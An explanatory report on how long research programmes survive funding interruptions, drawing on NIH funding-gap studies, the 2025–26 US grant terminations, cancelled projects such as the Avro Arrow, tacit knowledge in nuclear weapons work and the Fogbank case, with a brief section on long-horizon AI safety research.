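# Continuity of long research programmes when funders change priorities

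## How long research programmes are funded, and how funding stops

A long research programme is one that needs five to twenty years to produce usable results. Reactors, spacecraft, weapons and medicines can all take that long. Almost no funder commits money for the whole period at once. Legislatures approve money one year at a time, finance ministries settle budgets in a spending review every few years, and private donors give for as long as they wish. The people running a long programme therefore have to secure its funding several times, often from officials or donors who did not originally choose it. A reprioritisation is a funder's shift of money or backing from one line of research to another, for any reason. An interruption is a break in a programme's funding, whether it lasts six weeks or is permanent.

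The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is the R01. It runs for four or five years, but the projects it supports often span several such periods. Scientists have complained about this kind of mismatch since at least 1945, when Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed US wartime research, asked for stable funds that would allow long-range programmes. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024), a study of the NIH, cites his request.

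The agency's own budget covers an even shorter period. Congress funds the US government through twelve annual spending bills, which it had not finished by the start of December 2026. Agencies were running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds spending at existing levels. It expires on 11 December, and a lapse would be the third of the year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Another stopgap looks inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Stopgaps keep existing work going but generally prevent new starts unless Congress makes an exception, and agencies may slow their awards in the meantime (Mondaq, *FY2027 Federal Funding*). Even approved money can be slow to reach laboratories. By 30 June 2026, three-quarters of the way through the budget year, NIH had committed only half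 of that year's funds for outside researchers, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' brief *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026* (2026).

A yearly budget vote can create uncertainty for a programme even when its funding continues. In May 2025 President Trump proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% and ending funding for 55 missions. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) reported in January that Congress had kept the missions. Casey McGrath, a NASA astrophysicist, told Riddle (2026), in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*, that he had spent a year not knowing whether he would keep his job. He then learned that his mission was still funded, so a budget table would show no interruption.

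### Who pays, and on what terms

Businesses funded 75% of American research and development in 2024, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from NCSES, the US government's science statistics office, puts the 2024 total at an estimated $993 billion. About two-thirds of that spending was experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products. Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in view, came to about $145 billion, and the federal government is still its largest funder. So the research that takes longest to produce practical results probably depends most on the federal government, which sets its budget yearly.

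Philanthropy fills some of the gaps. At the Salk Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, about half the budget comes from federal grants. In *Science Can't Wait*, Lyumkis and Dixon describe how gifts helped both of them start their laboratories there, and how gifts can keep key staff in place when federal money is late. They want philanthropy to reinforce public funding but do not think it can replace it. A donor can back an unfashionable idea for a decade without persuading a legislature, but can also decide alone to stop.

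The legal form of the money matters as much as its origin. Under the U.S. Code (2021), an agency uses a contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's own use. It uses a grant when it wants to support a public purpose and does not expect to be closely involved in the work. (If it does expect to be, the right instrument is a cooperative agreement.) The practical differences, which the Department of Energy's *Grants/Contracts Differences* sets side by side, are large:

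| | Grant | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the work | The applicant | The government |
| What the recipient owes | Best efforts | The promised goods or services |
| Can the recipient walk away? | Yes, at any time | No |
| Renewal | Usually possible | Usually not |
| Claims against the government | None | Possible |

A grant suits research whose end nobody can specify, and the department notes that grants for basic research may last a very long time. The weakness of a grant is that when it runs out, the researcher has no claim on the agency, even after a long relationship with it.

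The third arrangement is the in-house programme, in which the funder's own staff do the work in its own laboratories. According to NCSES, the US government spent $142 billion (in 2017 dollars) on research and development in 2023, of which $61 billion went to its own laboratories and the research centres it funds, $44 billion to universities and $27 billion to businesses. An in-house programme has no renewal date, but no outside party has an agreement to enforce, and a manager can reassign the staff without cancelling anything.

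### The ways funding stops

Funders rarely announce that a programme is over. More often the money changes in one of these ways:

- Late renewal: the funder says yes, but the new money arrives after the old money has run out. More than a fifth of renewed R01 grants came over 30 days late, Tham and colleagues found. Bridge funding, short-term money that keeps a team together between two grants, exists for this gap.
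- Non-renewal: a grant ends on its due date and nothing follows, as when an R01 reaches the end of its four or five years and NIH turns down the application to renew it.
- Pause: the funder suspends payments or new awards, with or without a date for resuming. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, paused several funding calls while it reorganised its budgets, as Times Higher Education reported in February 2026.
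- Reduced scope: the programme continues with less. One of UKRI's councils, which runs large physics and astronomy facilities, has to bring its costs £162 million below forecast by 2030.
- Cancellation: the funder ends the work outright, as the US Navy did in 2021 with its railgun, a cannon that fires by electric current instead of powder.
- Change of mission: the organisation survives and its purpose changes. After a minister's letter in July 2025, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, turned towards defence and closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

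The ways funding stops can overlap. A pause with no end date is close to a cancellation for anyone on a fixed-term contract. A change of mission can end dozens of projects without appearing as a cut in any budget. Total spending is also a poor guide to what will happen to any one programme. UKRI's budget is due to rise to almost £10 billion a year by 2030, but its physics council must make savings over the same years.

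### Why it stops

Whether an interruption destroys anything of value depends a good deal on the reason for it, because only some reasons relate to the merit of the work.

The most direct reason to stop funding a programme is technical failure. If the central idea does not work, continuing achieves little, and the thing worth saving is a clear record of what went wrong. But a twenty-year programme can look like a failure for much of its life, so a funder who stops at year eight may be right about the idea or may have stopped too early. A funder can also reasonably stop because a better alternative exists. ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it dropped part of its Safeguarded AI programme because it expected ordinary commercial AI models to supply the missing capabilities anyway. If that forecast is right,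 continuing to fund the cancelled part would have wasted money.

It is harder to tell whether high costs count against a research programme. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, attributed part of the physics council's trouble to energy prices and exchange rates, which had added more than £50 million a year to its costs but are not evidence against the research. He also pointed to projects that had cost more than anyone foresaw. Those overruns do count against the projects, at least as investments.

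Of the reasons funding stops, politics and the funder's own collapse are the weakest evidence about the quality of the work. The Turing Institute's projects did not become worse science when a minister wanted more defence research. Still, an elected government is entitled to want defence research, and a public institute that could ignore such a request would be accountable to nobody. There is no similar justification when a funder collapses. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, the philanthropic fund that depended on its money failed too, regardless of the quality of the projects it supported.

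Funders usually have several reasons for stopping a programme, and they tend to give the most presentable one. This makes it difficult to tell afterwards how many interruptions were mistakes.

There is also a general case for letting funders stop programmes. Chapman argued bluntly in an open letter that unless UKRI makes choices, it will support nothing at the level needed to succeed. Every device for protecting a programme has the drawback that the protected money cannot go to a newer idea. Ring-fenced funding reserves money for one purpose by law, contract or rule, so that nobody can easily move it to another. Forward funding sets aside the whole cost of a multi-year grant at the start, instead of paying it from each year's budget. This protects the grants that get it but leaves less for other grants that year, which is why universities and hospitals worry about NIH's use of it, according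 to AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026). A staged commitment is a compromise in which the funder promises money in stages and releases each instalment when the programme meets agreed conditions. At the decision point between two stages, called a gate, the funder continues, changes or stops the work.

### What a programme accumulates

When funding stops, a programme that has run for ten years can lose people, know-how and objects as well as the next year's results. Its people have learned to work on the problem together. Lyumkis and Dixon note that many Salk laboratories depend on long-serving scientists with doctorates, who may lose their jobs when grants are late. Part of the programme's know-how is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on through practice and could not write down. Its objects include prototypes, test sites and samples, as well as digital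 objects such as data and code.

An organisation's institutional memory is what it can still find and use of its past work, through its people, records and routines. A restart means resuming work on the same problem after an interruption, with or without the original team and equipment. Its cost depends heavily on how much institutional memory is left. Some funders try to limit that cost through a planned shutdown, closing a programme so that others could resume it later. RAND, an American policy research organisation, calls this a "smart shutdown".

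Restoring funding does not by itself bring back lost staff or programmes. When Congress restored American science budgets for 2026, Riddle found that many of McGrath's NASA colleagues had already left and that the money would not necessarily revive the programmes agencies had cut.

### Long-horizon AI safety research

Much AI safety research produces useful results quickly. For example, when a team tests a new model for dangerous abilities, the developer can use the results the same month. Long-horizon AI safety research is work that researchers expect to take several years to produce results anyone can use.

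Mathematical assurance, for example, aims to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas ordinary testing shows only that the system behaved well in the cases somebody tried. Researchers first define formally what counts as safe, then describe the system and its surroundings precisely enough to reason about, then produce a proof that a small trusted program can check. Engineers have done this for some conventional software, but it is much harder for an AI system that acts in the physical world, because the proof is only as reliable as the description of the world it depends on.

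The other example is the theory of how training shapes a model's goals. A modern model's behaviour emerges from an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than from code that developers write line by line. Researchers in developmental interpretability study how a model's internal workings change during that process and when particular abilities appear. If the theory matured, developers might be able to predict from a training plan what kind of goals a model would have, which they cannot yet do.

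The nearest thing to a measurement of how much of the field is long-horizon in this sense comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate research areas, from a list of 105, on two five-point scales. For importance, the specialists rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that about $10 million more over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

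| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Access control for AI models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Eliciting a model's hidden knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Verifiable AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 | 3.29 | 7–8 |

Eight areas were rated highly important but not tractable on that scale. Most were security engineering, such as protecting a model's files from theft, and the rest concerned a deeper understanding of how models work. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and gave funders separate advice for the next two years and for years two to five. *Expert Survey*, IAPS's web page for the survey, likewise describes the hard security areas as needing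 more time and research.

The tractability scores are limited evidence about duration because nobody asked the specialists how long the work would take. A low score could mean that two years is too short, that $10 million is too little, or that the rater saw no way forward at any price, and each calls for a different kind of funding. Participation was also low. About one in ten of the people invited took part, and only four people scored access control.

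Mathematical assurance and developmental interpretability also did not receive a strong endorsement in the survey. Both scored just under 4 on importance, so they missed the list of eight. Raters disagreed more about verifiable architectures, the closest match to mathematical assurance, than about any other area in the published ranking, with a standard deviation above 1.6 points on each five-point scale. A funder could take up such a programme on the advice of one group of experts, and a successor could end it in good faith after consulting another group just as well qualified.

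## What happens to the people when the money stops

Salaries are the largest cost on most research grants, so a laboratory head whose money stops has little else to cut. Tham and colleagues found that the median laboratory with a single R01, the standard NIH grant, spent about $13,900 a month on staff and about $900 on outside suppliers. They also interviewed six laboratory heads who had been through a funding gap. All six worried constantly about gaps and feared losing staff more than any other consequence. One described a technician who had started another job by the time the renewed grant arrived.

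### Following the staff of late grants

Tham and colleagues followed people through tax records to see where they ended up, which surveys rarely show. They began with R01 grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 and that NIH later renewed. They used payroll data from 33 universities to identify the people each laboratory had paid in the year before its grant expired. The US Census Bureau then linked those people to its tax and unemployment-insurance records, which cover almost every job in the country. The researchers could see whether a university, another American employer or nobody in the United States was paying each student, technician and professor in a given year.

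One study compared laboratories whose new money arrived within 30 days of the old money running out with laboratories that waited longer. The fifth of laboratories that waited longer had a median gap of 88 days. The main sample was 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each had only one R01 grant.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed, because the groups might have differed from the start. In the laboratories with on-time money, the share of people with no US job rose from 4.2% in the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years after it. This rise of about 8 points would have happened anyway, as students graduate, visitors go home and older staff retire. In the laboratories with late money, the share rose by 3 points more, which Tham and colleagues attribute to the gap in funding. They describe this as an increase of almost 40% because they compare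 it with the 8-point rise, not with the total number of staff.

These findings depend on the assumption that the two groups would have changed alike if every grant had arrived on time. That looks reasonable, because the groups had been changing in similar ways before the grants expired, and the laboratories were similar in size, staffing and funding. Those whose grants arrived late had published somewhat more. One worry is that weak applications have to go back for a second review, which makes a gap more likely. But when the researchers allowed for the number of resubmissions, the estimate hardly changed (3.2 points). They would have preferred to use the reviewers' scores, but these are confidential.

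The harm fell mostly on people without permanent jobs:

| Group, in laboratories with one R01 | People | Extra chance of having no US job | Change in earnings for those who stayed in US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,200 | 3.0 points | −20% |
| Graduate students and postdocs | 1,300 | 6.1 points | −20% |
| Other staff and undergraduates | 2,000 | 2.6 points | −34% |
| Faculty | 900 | 0.3 points | −5% |

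Both faculty figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

About half of the extra people without a US job after a funding gap were also missing from the 2020 census, so they had probably left the country. Among graduate students and postdocs, the share was 70%. American-born staff were more likely than foreign-born staff to stop working in the US after a gap, but nearly all the foreign-born staff who stopped went abroad.

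Emigrants might continue their research elsewhere, so Tham and colleagues looked for everyone's names in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. People who published nothing in a given year accounted for 87% of the rise in people without a US job, and for 96% of it among graduate students and postdocs. This evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because technicians and undergraduates seldom publish anyway and scientists at foreign companies may not either. For postdocs, though, it suggests that most did not move to a similar laboratory in another country.

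The people who stayed in American jobs earned about 20% less than their counterparts over the next five years. They also moved between university jobs more often and were no more likely to take a new job in industry, so a funding gap does not seem to have pushed them towards better-paid work.

NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study within the same budget year. It had reviewed the research and decided to continue it, so the staff losses came purely from the timing and cannot be justified by arguing that the projects were weak. A cancellation or a failed renewal presumably does more damage, but Tham and colleagues left those cases out, so their study does not measure how much more.

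A fifth of 4,200 people is about 840, and 3 points of that is roughly 25 people, so the study's finer breakdowns depend on very few careers. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of having no US job by 4.5 points, while longer gaps raised it by only 1.1 points, which could be zero. This is odd, because if lack of money drives people out, a longer gap should do at least as much harm. Tham and colleagues conclude that universities struggle to cover even short gaps, but with numbers this small, chance may also explain some of the difference.

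However, the comparison probably misses some harm. One laboratory head's union contract required the university to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure. Some people will leave after such a warning even if the money then arrives on time, and the study counts them in the group with no gap.

### Bridge funding

Month-by-month spending helps to explain the departures. Tham's *Science, Interrupted* (2020) used the same kind of university records to track laboratories from a year before a grant expired to a year after. Laboratories with one R01 and a late renewal spent 26% less than others in an average month, and 94% less in the worst month. Spending began to fall before the old grant ran out, presumably because laboratory heads expected the gap and cut back. It caught up about nine months after the grant expired.

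These records cover only grant money, so Tham could not see whether a university paid a postdoc from its own funds. The laboratories' actual work therefore probably fell by less than 94%. He also could not establish whether the laboratories published fewer papers, because the estimates were too imprecise.

Laboratories with two or more R01s barely changed their spending, since they could move people from the expiring grant to another one. Consistent with this, Tham and colleagues found no measurable effect of a funding gap on whether or where people worked in the tax records of 13,500 people in such laboratories. This is a problem for funders who want to spread grants more widely, because if more laboratories get one grant and fewer get two, more of them will have no other grant to move people to when one expires.

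Bridge funding covers some of a laboratory's costs while it waits to hear about a grant renewal, and the money usually comes from the university. Bridge funding ends when the new grant starts paying the salaries. If no grant arrives, the university has paid for a few months of work and the staff have had longer to find other jobs.

At $13,900 a month, covering the payroll through an 88-day gap costs about $40,000, a modest sum for a laboratory that receives around half a million dollars a year from NIH. Yet the laboratory heads said that bridge money, where it existed, was usually too little to keep people. A university grants administrator told Tham that it was more likely to go on one-time purchases such as equipment than on salaries. If the main harm from a gap is the loss of staff, the money would be better spent on salaries.

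Universities have a reason to be careful about bridge funding. While a laboratory waits for a renewal decision, nobody there knows whether its funding will resume, and only about one renewal application in five succeeds in a given year. A university that gave bridge funding to every applicant would mostly be paying staff whose grants were never renewed.

Even well-targeted bridge funding has a small effect on employment. These laboratories had about seven people each, so a 3-percentage-point effect means one extra person without a US job for roughly every five late renewals. Preventing that would cost about $200,000 if bridge funding worked perfectly. The money would also pay for three months of research in five laboratories and prevent other people from losing earnings, so the net cost of keeping that person in a US job is much lower. On these figures, there is a strong case for bridging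 grants that scored well in review but a poor one for bridging every grant.

NIH is better placed than a university to help laboratories through funding gaps, because it knows sooner which grants it intends to renew. Tham and colleagues suggest that earlier notice might be enough if laboratories could then find temporary money themselves. If such money is scarce, they would consider short-term insurance for the affected laboratories. They also raise the idea of paying more trainees through fellowships that do not depend on one laboratory head's grant.

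The evidence for bridge funding is still indirect. It comes mainly from laboratories with several grants. These laboratories are about twice as large as the others and may keep their people for other reasons. In their 2024 conference slides, Tham and colleagues left open whether universities could provide more insurance against interruptions in funding.

The timing of funding seems to matter as much as the amount. In April 2025 the US government froze almost all federal research money at Harvard, including a seven-year, $7 million grant held by Joan Brugge, who studies how breast cancer begins. WUSF's *After NIH grant cuts, breast cancer research at Harvard slowed* (2026) describes what followed. Brugge could no longer guarantee salaries, and some of her staff lost their own federal fellowships. She lost seven of her 18 people. The money came back in September, but the government had by then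 barred Harvard researchers from applying for new multi-year grants. When a judge lifted the ban, she had already missed the deadline to renew. Foundations and private donors then gave her enough to refill two posts for at least a year, but she found applicants wary.

### The terminations and delays of 2025 and 2026

Brugge's grant was one of thousands that the government stopped or held up in 2025. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH terminated 2,291 active grants between 28 February and 22 August, withdrawing $2.45 billion. Assistant professors, postdocs and doctoral students held 630 of them. The paper concludes that the cuts fell disproportionately on people early in their careers. That may be right, but the paper does not compare the terminated grants with NIH's whole portfolio, so it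 cannot show that 630 is more than the expected share. Not all the terminations were final. Harvard had 637 of them, and at least some of its funding later resumed.

Delays and a change in how NIH paid its grants also affected people whose grants had not been terminated. In 2025 NIH issued 5,564 fewer grants than in 2024, although its research budget fell by only about 1%, according to Fierce Biotech's *Despite delays, NIH grants generated a 250% return on $36.6B investment*. This was partly because NIH made more use of forward funding.

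Pratx, Yang and Scarpelli (2026) report in *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* that medical physicists received about $96 million from the main NIH institutes in 2024 and about $97 million in 2025. But money for new and renewed grants fell by 51%, and new R01s from the National Cancer Institute dropped from 17 to 4. Researchers halfway through a grant were fairly safe, but those up for renewal were in much more trouble, and the tax records had already shown that people leave at that point.

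Grant counts don't show what people did after the money stopped, and Oliveira and colleagues say they did not measure later careers. Most of the evidence on what happened to these people comes from voluntary surveys.

Azoulay, Sadun and Scur report the most careful of these surveys in *Before the Exodus?* (2026). When the cuts began, they were already studying how biomedical laboratories are managed, so they had a list of more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs that had not been compiled with science policy in mind. In March 2025 they asked those people about their current plans and their plans six months earlier. According to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), the share who thought they were likely to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%, and the share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States fell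 from 93% to 72%.

Respondents might remember the past as rosier than it was. Before the end of 2024, about a quarter of them had answered the question about satisfaction with their PhD, and their later recollections matched those answers. That check does not cover the questions about leaving. Only 916 people replied, a response rate of 8.3%, and anxious people may have been more likely to reply. Sadun told the Harvard Gazette that people do not always act on their stated plans.

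Other surveys are harder to generalise from:

- Dzurilla, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain*, found that 89% of respondents thought funding delays had affected their future careers. They recruited through mailing lists and analysed 142 replies.
- Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe (2026), in *Existential dread*, got answers from 55 of 56 associate professors of physics, and most reported harm to their research. All 56 held grants from one private foundation.
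- In a survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers by the news site STAT, 13% said their laboratories had lost people to other countries, as ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, noted. That is a share of laboratories, and it gives no idea of how many people went.

Evidence of actual departures is starting to appear. The American Institute of Physics asks new physics PhDs each winter where they are living. Mulvey (2026), in *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*, reports that the share of non-citizens who had left the country rose from 16% for the class of 2023–24 to 29% for the class of 2024–25, the largest one-year rise in about 30 years of the institute's reliable data. Among US citizens, the share rose from about 5% to almost 12% over two years. Because these people did move, the stated intentions in the biomedical survey are more believable. But the institute did not ask them why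 they left, and visa rules tightened in the same months, so the figures don't show whether they left because of a lost job offer or a refused visa.

Government laboratories keep personnel records, so departures there are easier to count. Dzurilla and colleagues cite an analysis by the journal *Science* that found 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health left federal jobs within a year, 14% of the total. NIH's workforce is down to about 17,100, its lowest in at least two decades, according to KFF Health News' *The NIH Workforce Is Its Smallest in Decades*. The departures include people who would have retired anyway and people who moved to the same work at a university or a company. Daniel Dulebohn, who left NIH after nearly two decades at one of its laboratories in Montana, told KFF Health News that he was thinking of leaving science altogether. Personnel records cannot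 be used to count how many of the others are leaving science.

### Where the expertise goes

Defenders of a threatened programme often say that its expertise will be lost, which can mean lost to the programme, to the country, or to everyone. The programme nearly always loses some expertise. Whether it is also lost to the country, or to everyone, depends on where the programme's people go.

Sean Eddy's laboratory at Harvard had more than a dozen researchers when NIH terminated his grant in 2025. He has since let almost all of them go and helped them find jobs elsewhere, according to Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026). Eddy thinks the cut set his work back by a decade, and at 60 he does not expect to make up the lost time. But biologists around the world still use the software his team wrote to compare DNA and protein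 sequences, and his former staff have taken their knowledge to other employers.

The tax records also suggest that some departures do less harm than they appear to. Just after a gap, people in the affected laboratories were 5 percentage points less likely to be working at an American university. Within about two years the difference had disappeared, because people in the other laboratories had left too, as students and postdocs are expected to. In many cases the laboratory lost a year or two of trained work, and the person then did much what they would have done anyway. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that "people who are good get picked up by other labs." The lasting loss is the smaller group who left American jobs and mostly stopped publishing.

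The best-known case of expertise surviving a cancellation is the Avro Arrow, a supersonic fighter that Canada cancelled in February 1959. Avro dismissed about 14,000 people almost at once. Within weeks NASA was hiring Avro engineers for the small group that was trying to put an American into orbit, and it eventually took on 32 of them. Jim Chamberlin, who had led the Arrow's technical design, went on to manage the early development of the two-man Gemini spacecraft. Owen Maynard became one of the leading engineers on the Apollo lunar module. Canada lost these people, but they arguably did more valuable work at NASA than they would have done on a fighter, which makes this an unusually favourable example for a funder's right to stop.

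The example is also flattering, because the 32 are famous for what they did next and were a tiny fraction of the people Avro dismissed. Some of the others found aerospace work in Britain and the United States, and many left the industry. Their careers are much less well documented.

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in October 1993, when its laboratory employed about 2,000 people. Some of the physicists moved to other accelerator laboratories. Other staff went into finance and software, where they could use their mathematics but not their knowledge of accelerators. Many of the American university groups that had been designing the collider's experiments joined the Large Hadron Collider in Europe, where teams found the Higgs boson in 2012. This was one of the discoveries the Texas machine had been meant to make, some years earlier.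 The Texas machine, which was never completed, would also have produced collisions at nearly three times the energy the European one was built for.

In both cases another employer was doing closely related work and was hiring at about the right time. That may matter more than anything the cancelling funder did. A general cut is more damaging than an isolated one because it also leaves other employers with less money to hire. Tham and colleagues measured funding gaps that hit one laboratory while its neighbours could still hire, and they expect broader instability to do more harm. Eddy would like a younger biologist to take over his empty laboratory and continue the work, but Harvard has a hiring freeze.

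Even when everyone finds good work, the team no longer exists. The Arrow engineers who went to NASA could not have resumed the Arrow there, and neither could the thousands of colleagues they left behind. Some of a team's knowledge is tacit and may not survive when its members take jobs in different places.

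## Know-how that was never written down

A team that expects to break up can write down what it knows. Records help, but people who inherit only the records often still cannot do the work. The fullest argument about why this happens concerns nuclear weapons. Governments have spent heavily on recording that work and stealing each other's records of it, so there is good evidence about how much records help.

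### The argument that a skill can be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi, two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that part of the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons exists only in the people who do the work, and disappears if they stop without training successors. They therefore thought that many people were largely wrong to believe that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the knowledge will always exist. The article is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

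Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, so that others can store, copy and send it without meeting its source. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses these definitions to examine where new nuclear states find their experts. The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the everyday example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but very few can explain.

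Copying a document takes far less time than writing it, but tacit knowledge passes between people who work side by side for a long time. Without that contact, a newcomer has to recreate it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why this should be easier than creating it the first time. A team that has only documents should therefore find the work hard, and if it tries to copy an earlier product, it may well end up with something different.

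They looked first at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists already knew most of the relevant physics and expected the rest to be fairly simple. The first plan for the laboratory, in autumn 1942, was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from extra tasks the laboratory took on, but much came from practical problems that had looked easy on paper.

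MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed dozens of current and retired staff at Los Alamos and at Livermore, its sister laboratory in California, mostly between 1989 and 1991. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still needed judgement to know which results to trust. One of them had tried and failed to put everything into a classified textbook, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". New designers learned by working with senior ones, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from 50 to 70.

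The factories depended on judgement too. No specification covered everything, so production workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, somebody had to decide whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each type of weapon.

The last body of evidence is the history of other countries' programmes:

| Programme | Began | First test | Years taken | Had people from an earlier programme | Began by copying |
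|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow. The documents let the team explore fewer alternatives than the Americans had, but Yuli Khariton, the team's leader, recalled that they did little to reduce the experimental work. When he asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number.

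Britain had sent more than 20 scientists to Los Alamos during the war. They had to leave their papers behind, so afterwards they helped to write a manual from memory. They could list the parts and explain the principle clearly, but they were much less sure how to make them. Britain meant to copy the American bomb but ended up with a different design. US officials have alleged that Pakistan later received a complete bomb design from China and still took several years to master it.

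The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because every country in it also had to produce its own nuclear material, and nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain, the one country with experienced people, was slower than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, though Britain also had less money and far less political urgency. Each country's first test seems to have worked, which counts against the strongest version of the argument, since some of those tests should have failed if the missing know-how had been very hard to recreate.

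The interviews have a different weakness. In the early 1990s American designers were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and it suited them to believe that their judgement would decay without tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this objection themselves. They answered that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This is a fair reply, but Spinardi (1998) later wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that claims about such knowledge are always open to debate, and that the sides people take tend to follow their interests.

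MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion is more modest than the word "uninvention" suggests. If a generation passed without anyone designing weapons, a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the craft, even with full records. It would still have some advantages over the original inventors, because it would know the task was possible and could hire people with related skills from civil industry. It might also settle for a cruder weapon that needed less skill. Most research programmes that restart would share the first two advantages, so a restart should usually be easier than the original work.

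A government that wanted to end a programme permanently would have reason to let its know-how be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped their argument would make disarmament easier to imagine. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge, and of the institutions and materials around it, among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

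MacKenzie and Spinardi describe tacit knowledge as something people carry with them, which is lost when they die unless they pass it on. In 2007, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, instead described it as something that arises between people and the tasks they are working on.

If know-how is stored in people's memories, a funder can preserve it by keeping those people employed, even on other work. But if it arises from doing the task, as Sims's view has it, an expert who has not done the task for ten years may have lost much of it, and paying that person's salary preserves less than it seems to. Sims's view also implies that capable newcomers who have the task, the equipment and enough time should develop know-how of their own, though it may not match what went before. The successful first tests abroad fit this view fairly well.

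### Fogbank

The best-known modern case of lost know-how is Fogbank, the code name of a material, its composition secret, used in the W76, a US Navy submarine warhead. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, began planning to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank.

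*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how Fogbank was made. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production buildings had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

At the start, NNSA listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile staff would practise at the pilot plant, and NNSA would look into a substitute material.

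The factory opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing building at its site in 30 years, the schedule had no slack, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction and could not settle the dispute. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the plant's funding to other warheads that then had higher priority. Work resumed in 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, but they did less work than NNSA had originally intended. NNSA dropped the substitute early, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a test record, and partly because NNSA had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

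In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems. NNSA declared an emergency effort, called Code Blue, which failed to meet the deadline. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
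- $23 million to develop a substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

Less than a third of the $69 million often quoted as the cost of losing the know-how went on relearning how to make Fogbank. The $69 million was also a small part of the cost of the whole programme, for which official estimates varied between $2.1 billion and $6.2 billion in those years. But it does not include the cost of building the new factory.

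Los Alamos published its own explanation in 2009, in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which quotes that article, staff reconstructed the process from historical records. The new process gave a purer material than the old one, but the warhead needed the old impurity. Staff changed the process to put the impurity back, and NNSA recertified it in 2008.

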